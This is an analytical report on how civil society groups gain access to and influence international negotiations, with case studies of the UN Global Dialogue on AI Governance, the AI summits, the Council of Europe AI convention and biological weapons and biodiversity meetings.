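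Average openness was low until 1990 and then rose strongly. Nearly three quarters of the rise came from existing bodies that changed their rules, and the rest from new bodies that were open from the start. But 86 bodies remained closed in 2010. Human rights bodies were by far the most open, and finance and security bodies were the least open.

Tallberg and colleagues then used 6,786 yearly observations to estimate which characteristics went with openness. The level of democracy among an organisation's members had the largest positive effect. Organisations were also more open if their members had strong incentives to break the rules. This supports the exchange theory, because outsiders can report violations that a secretariat would miss. Organisations that worked on security were much less open, which is discouraging for outsiders in talks on spyware and biological weapons.

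The technical complexity of a body's work made no detectable difference. This gives some reason to doubt that governments will open talks on AI or biotechnology to civil society because the subject is difficult. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that organisations may meet the need for expertise internally, as the International Whaling Commission does with a scientific committee of experts from its member states. The UN's AI panel is a looser example, because governments can consult it without giving advocacy groups a seat in any negotiation.

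Legitimacy explained access less well than earlier case studies had led the researchers to expect. They measured the spread of the idea that outsiders ought to take part by counting publications that used phrases such as "democratic deficit" and "participatory governance". Access grew as these phrases became more common, mainly after 1990, but a worldwide trend cannot explain why some organisations opened and others stayed closed. Protests against an organisation had no significant effect on access over the whole period, and they peaked around 2000, about ten years after access had begun to expand. The researchers concluded that the case studies had concentrated on the UN, the EU and the large economic organisations, where concern about legitimacy was unusually strong.

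Later work has narrowed the finding about democracy. In *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, Tallberg and Vikberg (2025) found that the mix of democratic and autocratic members is related to an organisation's design only in general-purpose organisations, such as the UN. Democracies and autocracies have less reason to want different rules in bodies with a single task.

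A dataset of written rules can show where outsiders were allowed to participate, but not how many did or whether anyone listened to them. It leaves out informal access, which is important in diplomacy, and does not distinguish companies from advocacy groups. The sample also excluded anything without a permanent body, so the AI summits would not have qualified. Because the study was observational, some unmeasured difference between open and closed organisations could explain part of the pattern.

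### Which groups think they have influence

For their study of influence, Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 900 non-governmental organisations between December 2011 and July 2012. Their definition covered advocacy groups, research institutes, trade unions, foundations and business associations. Some worked with the UN's central bodies and others with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the African Union, the Council of Europe or the Organization of American States. Interviewers surveyed the first group by telephone, with a response rate of 74 percent. The others received a web survey, with a response rate of 34 percent. A total of 423 organisations completed the questionnaire.

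Each organisation rated its own impact on policy from 1 to 10. It also reported how often it supplied expertise or stakeholders' views, how many opportunities for access it had, how many permanent staff it employed and how often it tried to mobilise public opinion. The table shows the estimated change in self-rated impact for each one-point rise on these scales. A dagger marks results that would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring if there were no relationship.

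| | UN | UNEP | Three regional organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations in the analysis | 173 | 55 | 57 |
| Supplying information (scale 0–6) | 0.38† | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Access (scale 0–3) | 0.52† | 1.09† | 1.28† |
| Permanent staff (scale 1–7) | −0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Mobilising public opinion (scale 0–9) | 0.03 | 0.07 | −0.27† |

Civil society groups with more access to an international body rated their impact higher at every body studied. At the UN, a group with many opportunities for access rated its impact about 1.6 points higher than a similar group with none, and the gap was more than 3 points at the other bodies. Groups that supplied information to the UN rated their impact there up to 2.3 points higher. Those that supplied more information to the UN or UNEP also reported better access, as exchange theory predicts. There was no such link at the regional bodies, perhaps because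 they deal more with human rights and security, where governments guard their control.

Public campaigns did not help, and groups that relied on them in the regional organisations felt less influential. The researchers suspect that groups turn to campaigning when they can't gain access. Groups allied with other non-profits rated their influence higher in the regional organisations but not at the UN, so the survey gives the network theory only partial support. It does not directly test the boomerang pattern, in which groups aim to influence a particular government. Groups active in decision-making rated their influence higher at the UN and lower at UNEP, so it is unclear how well the U-shape that French workshop participants described applies to international bodies.

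The researchers also interviewed 19 UN officials and national diplomats. When asked what made outside groups effective, 87 percent emphasised expertise, information on stakeholders' views and informal contacts. A French diplomat said that being loud is useless if the message doesn't fit into the diplomatic process.

The main weakness of the survey is that the same person rated both the group's access and its influence. Someone who feels listened to may well remember more opportunities to speak. Influence may also lead to access, as well as the other way round. The researchers checked for misreporting. Organisations that depend on membership fees have a motive to exaggerate their influence, and businesses have a motive to play theirs down, but neither group's ratings differed significantly from the rest. These checks would miss exaggeration common to all the organisations.

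Self-ratings also cannot settle the argument about co-optation. Tallberg and colleagues took the strong effect of access on self-rated influence as evidence against the view that governments grant access merely to silence opposition. But an organisation that had lowered its demands could also report good access and plenty of influence. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to compare the organisation's original proposals with the text governments adopted.

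### Whether the public cares

If governments admit civil society to gain legitimacy, the public should think better of negotiations that include it than of those that don't. Bernauer and Gampfer (2013), in *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, tested this in three survey experiments on climate talks. Gampfer (2013), in *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?*, reports that the participants came from many countries and were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks.

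In the first experiment, participants filled five places in their country's delegation from a list of government agencies and civil society organisations. Most chose two or three of each. Before choosing, some read that negotiations should be transparent and representative, some read that negotiations should produce an effective result, and the rest read nothing. What they read made no difference to their choices. Participants evidently wanted civil society in the delegation, but the experiment did not show why.

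In the second experiment, one set of participants saw a delegation of only government officials, and another saw one that also included members from an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. Both sets gave almost the same ratings for how transparent and representative the talks would be, and for whether the delegation had the skills to reach a good agreement. Participants somewhat distrusted the business representatives but rated environmental groups, scientists and officials about equally.

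The third experiment began in the same way, but after giving their ratings, participants learned that the delegation would change the following year. Ratings fell sharply on all three measures when civil society was going to be removed, and rose substantially when it was going to be added. People seem to pay little attention to who is in a delegation until they learn that it is changing.

It may therefore be safer for a government never to admit outsiders than to admit them and remove them later. The host of a new AI summit could issue a short guest list without much public reaction. The Council of Europe took a greater risk in 2023 when it moved the drafting of its AI convention away from observers it had already accepted, at least if many people heard about it. When funding cuts leave a group unable to afford the flight, it stops coming, and journalists have no decision to exclude it that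 they can report. If the public reacts only to changes it hears about, governments may face no backlash for these absences.

The experiments' participants read about an imaginary delegation and had nothing at stake, which is very different from living with a real agreement. Asking them the same questions again right after telling them about a change may also have hinted that the change should matter. The experiments also put civil society inside national delegations, where it is closer to the negotiation than it would be as an observer. Opinions on who should govern AI can depend heavily on the question asked. *Lost in Translation* cites a poll in which people preferred AI companies to do the regulating, although only 21 percent trusted technology companies to regulate themselves.

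Governments' behaviour also gives the legitimacy theory some support. Across 178 environmental agreements, countries were more likely to ratify those that gave non-state actors greater access to meetings. Easier ratification is a practical benefit of openness, though it need not come from public opinion, since groups that attended the talks may also have lobbied for ratification at home.

### How five forums become one

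Staff numbers had no reliable effect on influence in the survey by Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, and one UN official told them that "it is not a question of staff resources or financial resources". But the survey could have missed harm from funding cuts. About half of the organisations that declined the telephone survey cited a lack of resources, and those too poor to work with the UN at all were never in the sample. The questionnaire also asked each organisation only about the body where it was most active, so an organisation that had given up four forums to concentrate on a fifth could have returned the same answers as before.

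An illustrative budget, with invented figures, shows how quickly that can happen. Suppose an organisation has an income of $500,000 a year. It spends $300,000 on fixed costs, such as rent, accounts and its permanent staff, and following one forum properly costs another $40,000 for travel, research and preparation. The number of forums it can follow is its income minus its fixed costs, divided by the cost per forum and rounded down:

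(500,000 − 300,000) ÷ 40,000 = 5

Then it loses 30 percent of its income, which leaves $350,000. If its fixed costs stay the same, it has $50,000 for everything else:

(350,000 − 300,000) ÷ 40,000 = 1.25

After losing 30 percent of its income, the organization can follow only one forum, with $10,000 left over. Its international work has fallen by 80 percent because it pays rent and salaries first. If it had lost more than 32 percent, it could not have afforded any forum.

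The organisation can recover some of this by cutting its fixed costs:

| Fixed costs | Cut in fixed costs | Left for forums | Forums it can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | None | $50,000 | 1 |
| $270,000 | 10% | $80,000 | 2 |
| $230,000 | 23% | $120,000 | 3 |
| $190,000 | 37% | $160,000 | 4 |
| $150,000 | 50% | $200,000 | 5 |

To return to five forums, the organisation would have to halve its fixed costs. The table also overstates what such cuts would achieve, because much of that money pays the people who know the forums. If the organisation dismissed its policy director, it might have to hire consultants to read drafts and brief diplomats. With fixed costs of $210,000, it could follow three forums at $40,000 each, but only two if the cost per forum rose to $60,000. According to the exchange theory, it might also lose access, because the departing staff would take much of what officials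 had valued.

Restrictions on the remaining money can make matters worse. If $100,000 of the $350,000 were a project grant that excluded rent and permanent salaries, the organisation would have only $250,000 to cover fixed costs of $300,000. It would be $50,000 short on those costs even though it had enough project money to attend two forums.

Which forum each organisation keeps also matters. Ten organisations with this budget could together send fifty delegations to the same five forums. After the cut they could send ten, and if all ten went to the best-known forum, the other four would have none.

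## Who takes part, by the numbers and in participants' own accounts

If organisations are leaving some forums to concentrate on others, attendance figures should eventually show it. Organisers readily publish these figures but seldom explain whom they counted, and they often group advocacy organisations with companies and universities.

### Four totals for one meeting

At least four different attendance totals have been given for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The co-chairs' summary puts attendance at more than 3,000, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. On the opening day, co-chair Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador, told journalists there were more than 4,000, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. ICAAD, a human rights organisation, reports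 more than 4,200. The lowest total comes from a later talk by the co-chairs, described in the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

| Account | Participants | Countries | Outside organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-chairs' summary, via CADE | More than 3,000 | 163 | More than 1,000 |
| Tammsaar on the first day | More than 4,000 | Garbled in the transcript | 1,800 "entities" |
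| ICAAD | More than 4,200 | Nearly 170 | Not given |
| Global Network Initiative | 2,200 | More than 100 | Not given |

The higher figures may include people who registered but did not attend. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*, an annotated list of AI documents, describes the 4,200 as "registered" participants. The figure in the co-chairs' summary is probably the safest, because they wrote the summary after the meeting and had time to check. It is unclear what the 2,200 refers to.

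The summary's 1,000 organisations include companies, universities, technical bodies and international organisations as well as civil society groups. So fewer than 1,000 were civil society groups, whether or not academics are counted as civil society, but the total doesn't show how many.

The count of countries is easier to interpret. Tammsaar recalled the UN Secretary-General telling the co-chairs that, not long before, more than 100 countries had not been involved in AI affairs. Bringing 163 delegations together was therefore an achievement in itself. But Aneja and Gupta point out that the United States, home to many of the leading AI developers, stayed out of the Dialogue or took little part in it.

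Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the 1,532 written inputs came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group, but they give no percentages. More than three quarters of the world's people live there, so the two continents could still be under-represented. The number of inputs also does not equal the number of organisations, because individuals could write in and a coalition could send one text for many groups.

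### New Delhi and the Pall Mall conference

Participants at AI summits are harder to count because the summits are partly trade fairs. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* compares them to shows of "industrial prowess". A headcount for the New Delhi summit in February 2026 would mix exhibition visitors with people who came to discuss rules.

More useful figures exist for the two days of meetings organised during the summit week by MAP-AI, a project to help outsiders take part in AI governance. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Phase One* reports that close to 300 academic and civil society participants attended a private forum on 16 February. A public event the next day drew more than 400 people from over 55 countries, including officials and company staff. *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance* (Sarkar, 2026) reports 500 participants and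 about 120 speakers. If the 500 covers both days, roughly 200 people must have attended both (300 + 400 − 500).

On Sarkar's figures, nearly one participant in four spoke, a far higher share than the UN could offer. But MAP-AI had designed the programme for outsiders, and officials heard the speeches only if they chose to attend. The organisers were partly responding to the 2025 summit in Paris, whose hosts were criticised for inviting very few civil society and academic organisations, particularly from poorer regions. According to Tech Policy Press, New Delhi gave civil society more ways to take part, but groups other than governments and companies still had limited power over agendas and outcomes.

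The code of practice from the 2025 Pall Mall conference on spyware lists only its official supporters, not the researchers, companies and advocacy groups that attended, so it can't be used to count civil society participants.

### Eighty-three names at the biological weapons talks

Meetings under the Biological Weapons Convention leave a much better record, because the organisers publish everyone's name and job title. The BWC Working Group's *List of participants* (2025), which covers two weeks of talks in August 2025, has 83 entries under 28 non-governmental organisations. One name appears twice, under a consultancy and a university, so there were probably 82 people.

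Eight of the 28 organisations are universities or university centres, and they account for 21 entries. If academics are not counted as civil society, 20 organisations and 62 entries remain. Those 20 still include at least one limited company, the consultancy Biosecure.

Seven organisations together brought more than half of the attendees, while ten sent one person each. NTI, the American non-profit, brought ten people, as many as the Chinese government. Five of NTI's ten worked elsewhere, including the founder of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the chief operating officer of a consortium on treatments for emerging diseases. A large delegation can therefore bring in people whose employers don't appear on the list.

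Some outside experts attended as members of government delegations. Germany's delegation included a researcher from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, Ireland's a microbiologist from Trinity College Dublin, and South Korea's a manager from a biotechnology industry association. A count of non-governmental participants leaves these experts out, although they may have had more access to the negotiations than anyone it includes. The list also omits the non-governmental organisations' home countries, which rules out a regional breakdown, and doesn't show whether their representatives stayed for two weeks or an afternoon.

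### Shares of a small expert group

The Convention on Biological Diversity's expert group on synthetic biology met in Montreal in May 2026 with 28 people present. Its official record, *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2026), lists 16 experts from parties to the convention, one from a non-party government, eight from observer organisations, and one each from indigenous peoples and local communities, women's organisations and youth organisations.

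- Governments: (16 + 1) ÷ 28 = 60.7 percent
- Observer organisations: 8 ÷ 28 = 28.6 percent
- Indigenous, women's and youth groups: 3 ÷ 28 = 10.7 percent

Five more experts, four from parties and one from an organisation, could not attend. Including them brings the membership to 33 and changes the shares slightly. If the absent organisational expert came from an observer organisation, governments would have 21 members (63.6 percent), observer organisations nine (27.3 percent) and the three other groups three in total (9.1 percent).

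Governments named roughly three in five of the experts by either count. The other two fifths should not all be counted as civil society, because observer organisations can include industry associations and universities. In their declarations of interest, one expert reported working for a biotechnology company, another reported holding a patent on gene drives (genetic changes that spread through wild populations), and a third said that the organisation that nominated them had members from both academia and industry. The treaty's secretariat decided that none of the disclosed interests prevented anyone from taking part objectively.

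Organisations had a larger share of the online discussion that preceded the meeting. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026) records 185 contributions to a two-week forum in February and March, 92 from 33 organisations and 93 from 27 governments. Organisations sent only nine of the 29 written submissions made earlier in the process. These organisations included the campaign groups Third World Network and Testbiotech, but also McMaster University and the Global Industry Coalition.

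Online participation costs less than a flight to Montreal, and the number of places doesn't have to be limited. That may explain why organisations were better represented in the forum than in the expert group, although the low number of written submissions suggests that low cost alone doesn't ensure participation.

### Why groups stay away

Lists of participants leave out people who never tried to come. In the survey for CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, nearly half of the respondents said their organisations did nothing to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated, a third said they would like to, and 17 percent said they already did. These shares add up to roughly 100 percent, so they appear to describe separate groups. If every organisation that wanted to take part could do so, the share taking part would roughly triple, from 17 percent to about half.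 Both figures would overstate interest across civil society if groups interested in AI were more likely to answer the survey.

A Ugandan organisation told CIVICUS that it lacked both the expertise to argue for responsible AI and the money to attend forums and workshops where it might gain that expertise. A Nigerian respondent described a national shortage of people who can audit AI systems for bias, which makes it hard to challenge the companies and agencies using them. More money would not immediately fix the shortage, because someone would first have to train the auditors.

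Funders' preferences also affect who takes part. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute said that money is plentiful in India for groups that want to build guardrails or work with AI companies, but not for those asking whether the police or welfare offices should use AI at all. "There is no money for that research," she said. If her experience is typical, many civil society groups could attend a meeting while the most sceptical ones are absent.

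In some countries, taking part is dangerous. Respondents told CIVICUS that governments might retaliate against groups that criticise official surveillance, for instance by cancelling their registration. One respondent working in Afghanistan gave security as a reason for staying out of AI advocacy, a problem that a travel grant would do little to solve.

Those that do want to travel face high fares and strict visa rules, which CIVICUS identifies as obstacles at both the AI summits and the UN Dialogue. Late notice makes both problems worse, as it did for the Nairobi group. ICAAD's account of the first Dialogue already included the dates of the second, 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, so participants have more time to prepare, but many will need American visas.

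Remote access helps only some of the people who can't travel. A respondent in South Sudan blamed poor connectivity for exclusion from AI discussions, and others may not be able to afford the data for a long video call. Language is also a barrier. An organisation in Jordan that wants to represent Arab civil society told CIVICUS that it struggles with "linguistic and logistical limitations" in debates held mostly in English.

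These costs rise with the number of forums. In 2026, an organisation interested in both AI and biotechnology could have had reason to attend meetings in New Delhi in February, Montreal in May, Geneva in early July, Nairobi at the end of July and Geneva again in August. The biodiversity treaty's online forum opened less than a week after MAP-AI's events in New Delhi. Organisers sometimes reduce travel by grouping meetings. According to CADE, the UN scheduled the AI Dialogue alongside the AI for Good summit and in the same week as a UN meeting on the information society. This saves a large organisation several flights, but an organisation that can send only one person has to choose between meetings held at the same time.

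Groups that already take part tend to have different complaints from those that don't. Participants in Renaissance Numérique's workshops mentioned the lack of feedback on submissions, which also came up at MAP-AI's meeting in Geneva, attended by 180 people according to the Global Network Initiative. Many of CIVICUS's respondents explained why they had not started taking part. Interviewers at the meetings will therefore tend to find people who feel ignored and miss those who couldn't afford to come.

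### How many governments include civil society at home

A group that can't reach Geneva may still be able to influence its own government's position. The *Global Index on Responsible AI*, published by a South African think tank, measures whether governments make this possible. Its researchers examined public evidence from 135 countries and jurisdictions, covering November 2023 to September 2025 (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026). They defined civil society to include research organisations, unions and community groups. The first edition also assessed the activities of academia and companies, but the second dropped both categories.

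One indicator covers government mechanisms for including civil society in AI policy. Researchers looked for three things:

1. Did the government consult civil society organisations while drafting its national AI policy?
2. Does the policy provide for continuing participation or oversight, and does it address diversity, accountability and resources for taking part?
3. Are any mechanisms for participation operating now?

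The score combines the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, with half credit for the second item if the policy was still a draft. Including resources was sensible, since an invitation without money for staff or travel mostly helps groups that can already pay for both.

According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, 36 of the 135 countries (27 percent) had working mechanisms for civil society to take part in AI policy, while 73 had adopted a national AI policy or an equivalent. At least 37 countries therefore had a policy but no such mechanism.

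A country can rank well overall without such a mechanism. The index has five equally weighted parts, and civil society engagement makes up 10 percent of each. In the part on public services, this indicator accounts for all of that 10 percent, so it is worth at most 2 points out of 100 in a country's overall score, before any penalty for misusing AI.

Adeleke and colleagues also caution that the index does not measure whether these arrangements are effective. A committee that meets once a year and one that rewrites a bill could both count as operational, so the index is better evidence of the opportunity to take part than of what participants achieved. Governments that publish little may also score too low, because researchers needed public documents to give them credit.

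### Why a full room is weak evidence of influence

Attendance figures don't show whether officials listened to participants, and at a very large meeting they probably could not have heard most of them. If each of the 1,000 outside organisations at the UN Dialogue had spoken for three minutes, their statements would have taken 50 hours, which is longer than the whole two-day meeting.

Attendance at the UN Dialogue may also have been high because the stakes were low, since governments were not negotiating a text there. The 28 experts in Montreal wrote conclusions for the treaty's subsidiary bodies to use in preparing a decision, but they ran out of time and reached only one of their five priority topics, AI and computational biology. Two meetings can't establish a general rule, but they show that a larger meeting does not necessarily have more influence over a decision.

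Written submissions have a similar weakness. Civil society sent the most to the UN Dialogue, but governments were the only group to make capacity-building their top priority, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. If capacity-building also comes first in the common understandings that governments plan to negotiate in 2027, the number of civil society submissions will have had little effect on that point. If it doesn't, civil society may be partly responsible, but so may companies, academics or a few governments that changed their minds.

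Aneja and Gupta argue that putting officials, executives and activists in the same room does not make them equally powerful. They add that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of AI's harms, so a shortage of places to discuss them is no longer the main problem. This is probably right for well-studied harms such as discrimination. It is less convincing for frontier AI, because new models keep producing evidence that governments have not yet heard.

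Attendance still matters, because people who are absent can't have the informal conversations that UN officials and diplomats told Tallberg and colleagues were useful. Attendance figures are most informative when the same organiser counts the same thing each year. Anyone comparing the lists for the biological weapons talks would notice if NTI sent four people instead of ten, or if the ten organisations with one representative stopped attending. The UN Dialogue could lose that many people and still report more than 3,000 participants.

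## Artificial intelligence: what civil society asked for and what governments adopted

Process tracing, which follows an outside proposal through successive drafts of a text, gives better evidence of influence than attendance at the meeting that discussed it. A proposal counts here as influential if its wording first appeared in an outside submission, remained in the final text, and probably would not have come from a government anyway. The last condition is usually the hardest to meet, because diplomats and advocacy groups read the same reports and borrow phrases from the same UN resolutions.

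The Oxford academics' proposal that the UN's AI panel publish ad hoc reports fails the first of these tests. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February, already allowed for "specialized briefs", and the Oxford comments responded to a draft released in March.

The method misses influence that does not show up in a draft. A group may talk a delegation out of a bad paragraph before anyone writes it down, or scientists may put a subject on the agenda without proposing any wording.

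### The AI summits, from catastrophic risk to investment

Civil society had some influence on the first AI summit. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed it, and Britain announced the summit about a week later. At Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries and the EU warned in their declaration of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It is hard to say how much the non-profit contributed, because the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all met the British prime minister in May.

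Britain's guest list for the summit was short but fairly mixed, with both the Center for AI Safety and the AI Now Institute, a research group known for criticising technology companies. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

In Seoul in May 2024, governments widened the agenda from safety to include innovation and inclusivity, and 16 companies promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. The companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing those risks. By February 2025, when France hosted the AI Action Summit, the main focus had shifted to investment. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment for France, and the American vice-president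 told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States did not.

India chose development as its theme. More than 90 countries, including China and the United States, signed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, according to Tech Policy Press. The signatories endorsed wider access to AI resources, national sovereignty and locally relevant innovation. They did not address human rights or set up any way to track their voluntary commitments.

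Civil society groups had more ways to take part in the later summits. France gave them places on a steering committee and in working groups, but the results were mixed and access to the main event was restricted. India set up its own working groups and accredited civil society sessions as part of the programme, but excluded civil society on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and executives. Writers in Tech Policy Press call this mix of more invitations and little power a "participation paradox". Some of these writers ran civil society events in New Delhi, which gave them both an interest in the outcome and a close view of it.

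Host governments negotiate summit declarations in private, so drafts can't be properly compared. Groups from poorer countries wanted wider access to AI, as did the Indian government as host, and the declaration includes it. Groups also wanted human rights and a way of checking on promises, but the host had prioritized neither, and the declaration leaves both out. The groups' successes therefore seem to reflect agreement with the host more than influence over it.

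### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. An early draft, published in January 2023, was closer to what civil society wanted than the final text was. The draft applied to AI systems whether a public authority or a private company was responsible for them, and excluded only national defence.

The United States and some other non-European countries then sought to limit the treaty to the public sector. By early 2024 the negotiators were considering versions that would have let governments exempt most companies. Dozens of civil society organisations and academics asked the negotiators in an open letter to cover the public and private sectors equally, and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence.

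Governments responded in Article 3 of the treaty, which requires them to apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, governments must "address risks and impacts", but each can choose between applying the treaty's principles and obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". The treaty therefore covers a welfare agency that uses software to detect fraud, along with any contractor that runs the software, while the rules for a private employer that uses similar software to reject job applicants depend on what its own government decides.

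The groups got much less of what they wanted on national security. Governments don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although these activities must be consistent with international law, including human rights law. The treaty doesn't cover national defence.

The clause on companies is weaker than the groups asked for but better, from their point of view, than a treaty covering only the public sector. The groups may have helped to prevent such a treaty, but a compromise would probably have emerged without the open letter. Euractiv reported in January 2024 that the European Commission, which was negotiating for the EU, was preparing to resist an exemption for companies. The national security exemption appeared after the committee had excluded observers from its drafting. This may have reduced the groups' influence, though the governments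 that wanted the exemption would presumably have insisted on it with observers present too.

### Five months of drafts at the UN

The resolution that created the UN's AI panel and Global Dialogue went through at least five drafts between March and July 2025. Several of the drafts are public, and some of the organisations that tried to change them have public comments too.

The most likely case of civil society influence is a rule about conflicts of interest. The March draft required candidates for the panel to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they were nominated. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents business, welcomed this rule as it stood (ICC, 2025). In ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), seven advocacy groups and three individual researchers asked for disclosure to be "an ongoing requirement",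 to guard against capture by companies or domination by states.

The second revision, in June, included the words "on an ongoing basis" but only encouraged candidates to comply. The resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in August kept the words and made compliance compulsory. The request came before the wording, but a government could have added it anyway, since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), an obvious model for the UN's AI panel, already expected its authors to keep their declarations up to date. The drafts do not identify who wrote the line.

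A second proposal was added to the draft text and later removed. On 20 February, Access Now (2025) called for an independent committee to choose the panel's members. The Elements Paper listed a selection committee eight days later, but among points drawn from consultations with governments, so some governments may have had the idea first. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes the 15 May version, in which a committee of 20 would have appointed the panel. Governments would have nominated half of the committee, and the UN Secretary-General would have appointed the rest. The June draft no longer included the committee. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called that draft "a clear regression" and reported that the G77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, wanted governments to lead AI governance.

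Access Now had also asked for a public call for nominations, and governments kept an open call with published criteria. From the applicants, the Secretary-General recommended 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that more than 2,600 people applied, which is about 65 for each place. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates.

Successive drafts moved away from what the groups wanted on the scope of the new bodies. The groups had wanted international law, including the law of armed conflict, as a foundation for both the panel and the Dialogue. The June draft mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing an earlier agreement. The third revision stated that the resolution itself did not cover military AI, and the fourth also restricted the activities of the panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters, a limit that remains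 in the final text. The groups also wanted a defined role for the UN's human rights office, which the resolution does not mention, although it lists human rights as one of seven topics for discussion.

Business and civil society sometimes wanted the same thing. Both objected to the March draft's description of the Dialogue as "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder". ICC proposed "governments and all relevant stakeholders" instead, and the resolution uses that phrase. Governments had already approved the phrase in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, so its use in the resolution is poor evidence that anyone influenced the text, beyond perhaps reminding diplomats of the earlier wording.

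### What the first Dialogue produced

Civil society's first requests to the Dialogue concerned its format. In April 2026 a coalition sent the co-chairs a joint letter, which CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger participation in UN AI governance dialogue* attributes to more than 40 organisations. The copy in Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has 32 signatories, one of them a university centre.

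The signatories wanted at least half the time set aside for people from outside government, in sessions where those people and officials could answer each other. They also asked for a civil society liaison to support the co-chairs, for background papers at least seven working days in advance, and for protection against reprisals. They wanted post-meeting reports explaining how the organisers had dealt with each contribution and where participants still disagreed.

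Two weeks before the letter, the organisers had offered outsiders a share in leading the thematic sessions, so the letter can't have caused that concession. The United Nations (2026) counted 366 expressions of interest in the offer from almost 200 people and organisations.

The request for a real exchange is easier to judge because civil society groups reported on it afterwards. In a read-out report published by the Global Network Initiative on 31 July, five coalitions praised the co-chairs but found that opportunities for governments and other participants to engage directly with each other "remained limited". Women and Indigenous peoples, among others, were insufficiently represented.

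The coalitions also used the read-out to try to shape the co-chairs' unfinished summary. They wanted it to state explicitly that international human rights law already governs how people design, sell and use AI. They asked for human rights impact assessments before harm occurs, international cooperation on companies' liability, and a "precautionary approach" as the baseline. They also wanted the summary to name uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend.

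The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
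- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them will take investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Parts of the co-chairs' summary resemble the read-out. The coalitions had argued that countries need the ability to govern AI and its data as well as to use AI, and the summary makes a similar point about capacity and access. But capacity was governments' top priority in their own submissions, so they needed no persuading. The point about human rights closely follows the 2025 resolution. The co-chairs also had no room in 18 pages to explain what happened to each of the 1,532 written inputs.

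The table sets requests from the treaty and the UN process against their outcomes.

| Request | Who made it | Outcome | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold companies to the same rules as public authorities | Civil society groups and academics, 2024 | Each government chooses how to address companies' risks | Weak, because the EU also opposed an exemption |
| Reject a blanket exemption for national security | The same groups | Governments may exempt national security activities | None |
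| Make the UN panel's members keep disclosing their interests | Seven groups and three researchers, April 2025 | Governments made this compulsory | Fairly good, but a government could have thought of it |
| Let an independent committee choose the panel | Access Now, February 2025 | The idea entered a draft in May and was gone by June | Some at most, and temporary |
| Let officials and outsiders answer each other at the Dialogue | The joint letter, April 2026 | Direct engagement was limited, according to five coalitions | Little |
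| Name AI uses that governments should ban | Five coalitions, July 2026 | No ban is among the four areas of agreement | None so far |

### Experts on frontier AI

Scientists who study severe risks from frontier AI have had a different channel to governments, which asked for their advice. At Bletchley the UK government commissioned a report on the science of AI safety, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the work. Other academics write the report with him, and representatives of the participating countries sit on an advisory panel. Most of the writers count as civil society only if the term includes academics.

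The report had less influence on the summits than one might assume. The first full edition came out in January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. Governments therefore had the evidence they had commissioned, but still turned to investment and development. The report makes no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for governments with different policies to support but gives them nothing specific to adopt. It may have influenced officials in ways the declarations don't show, for instance by giving ministries a shared vocabulary for testing models.

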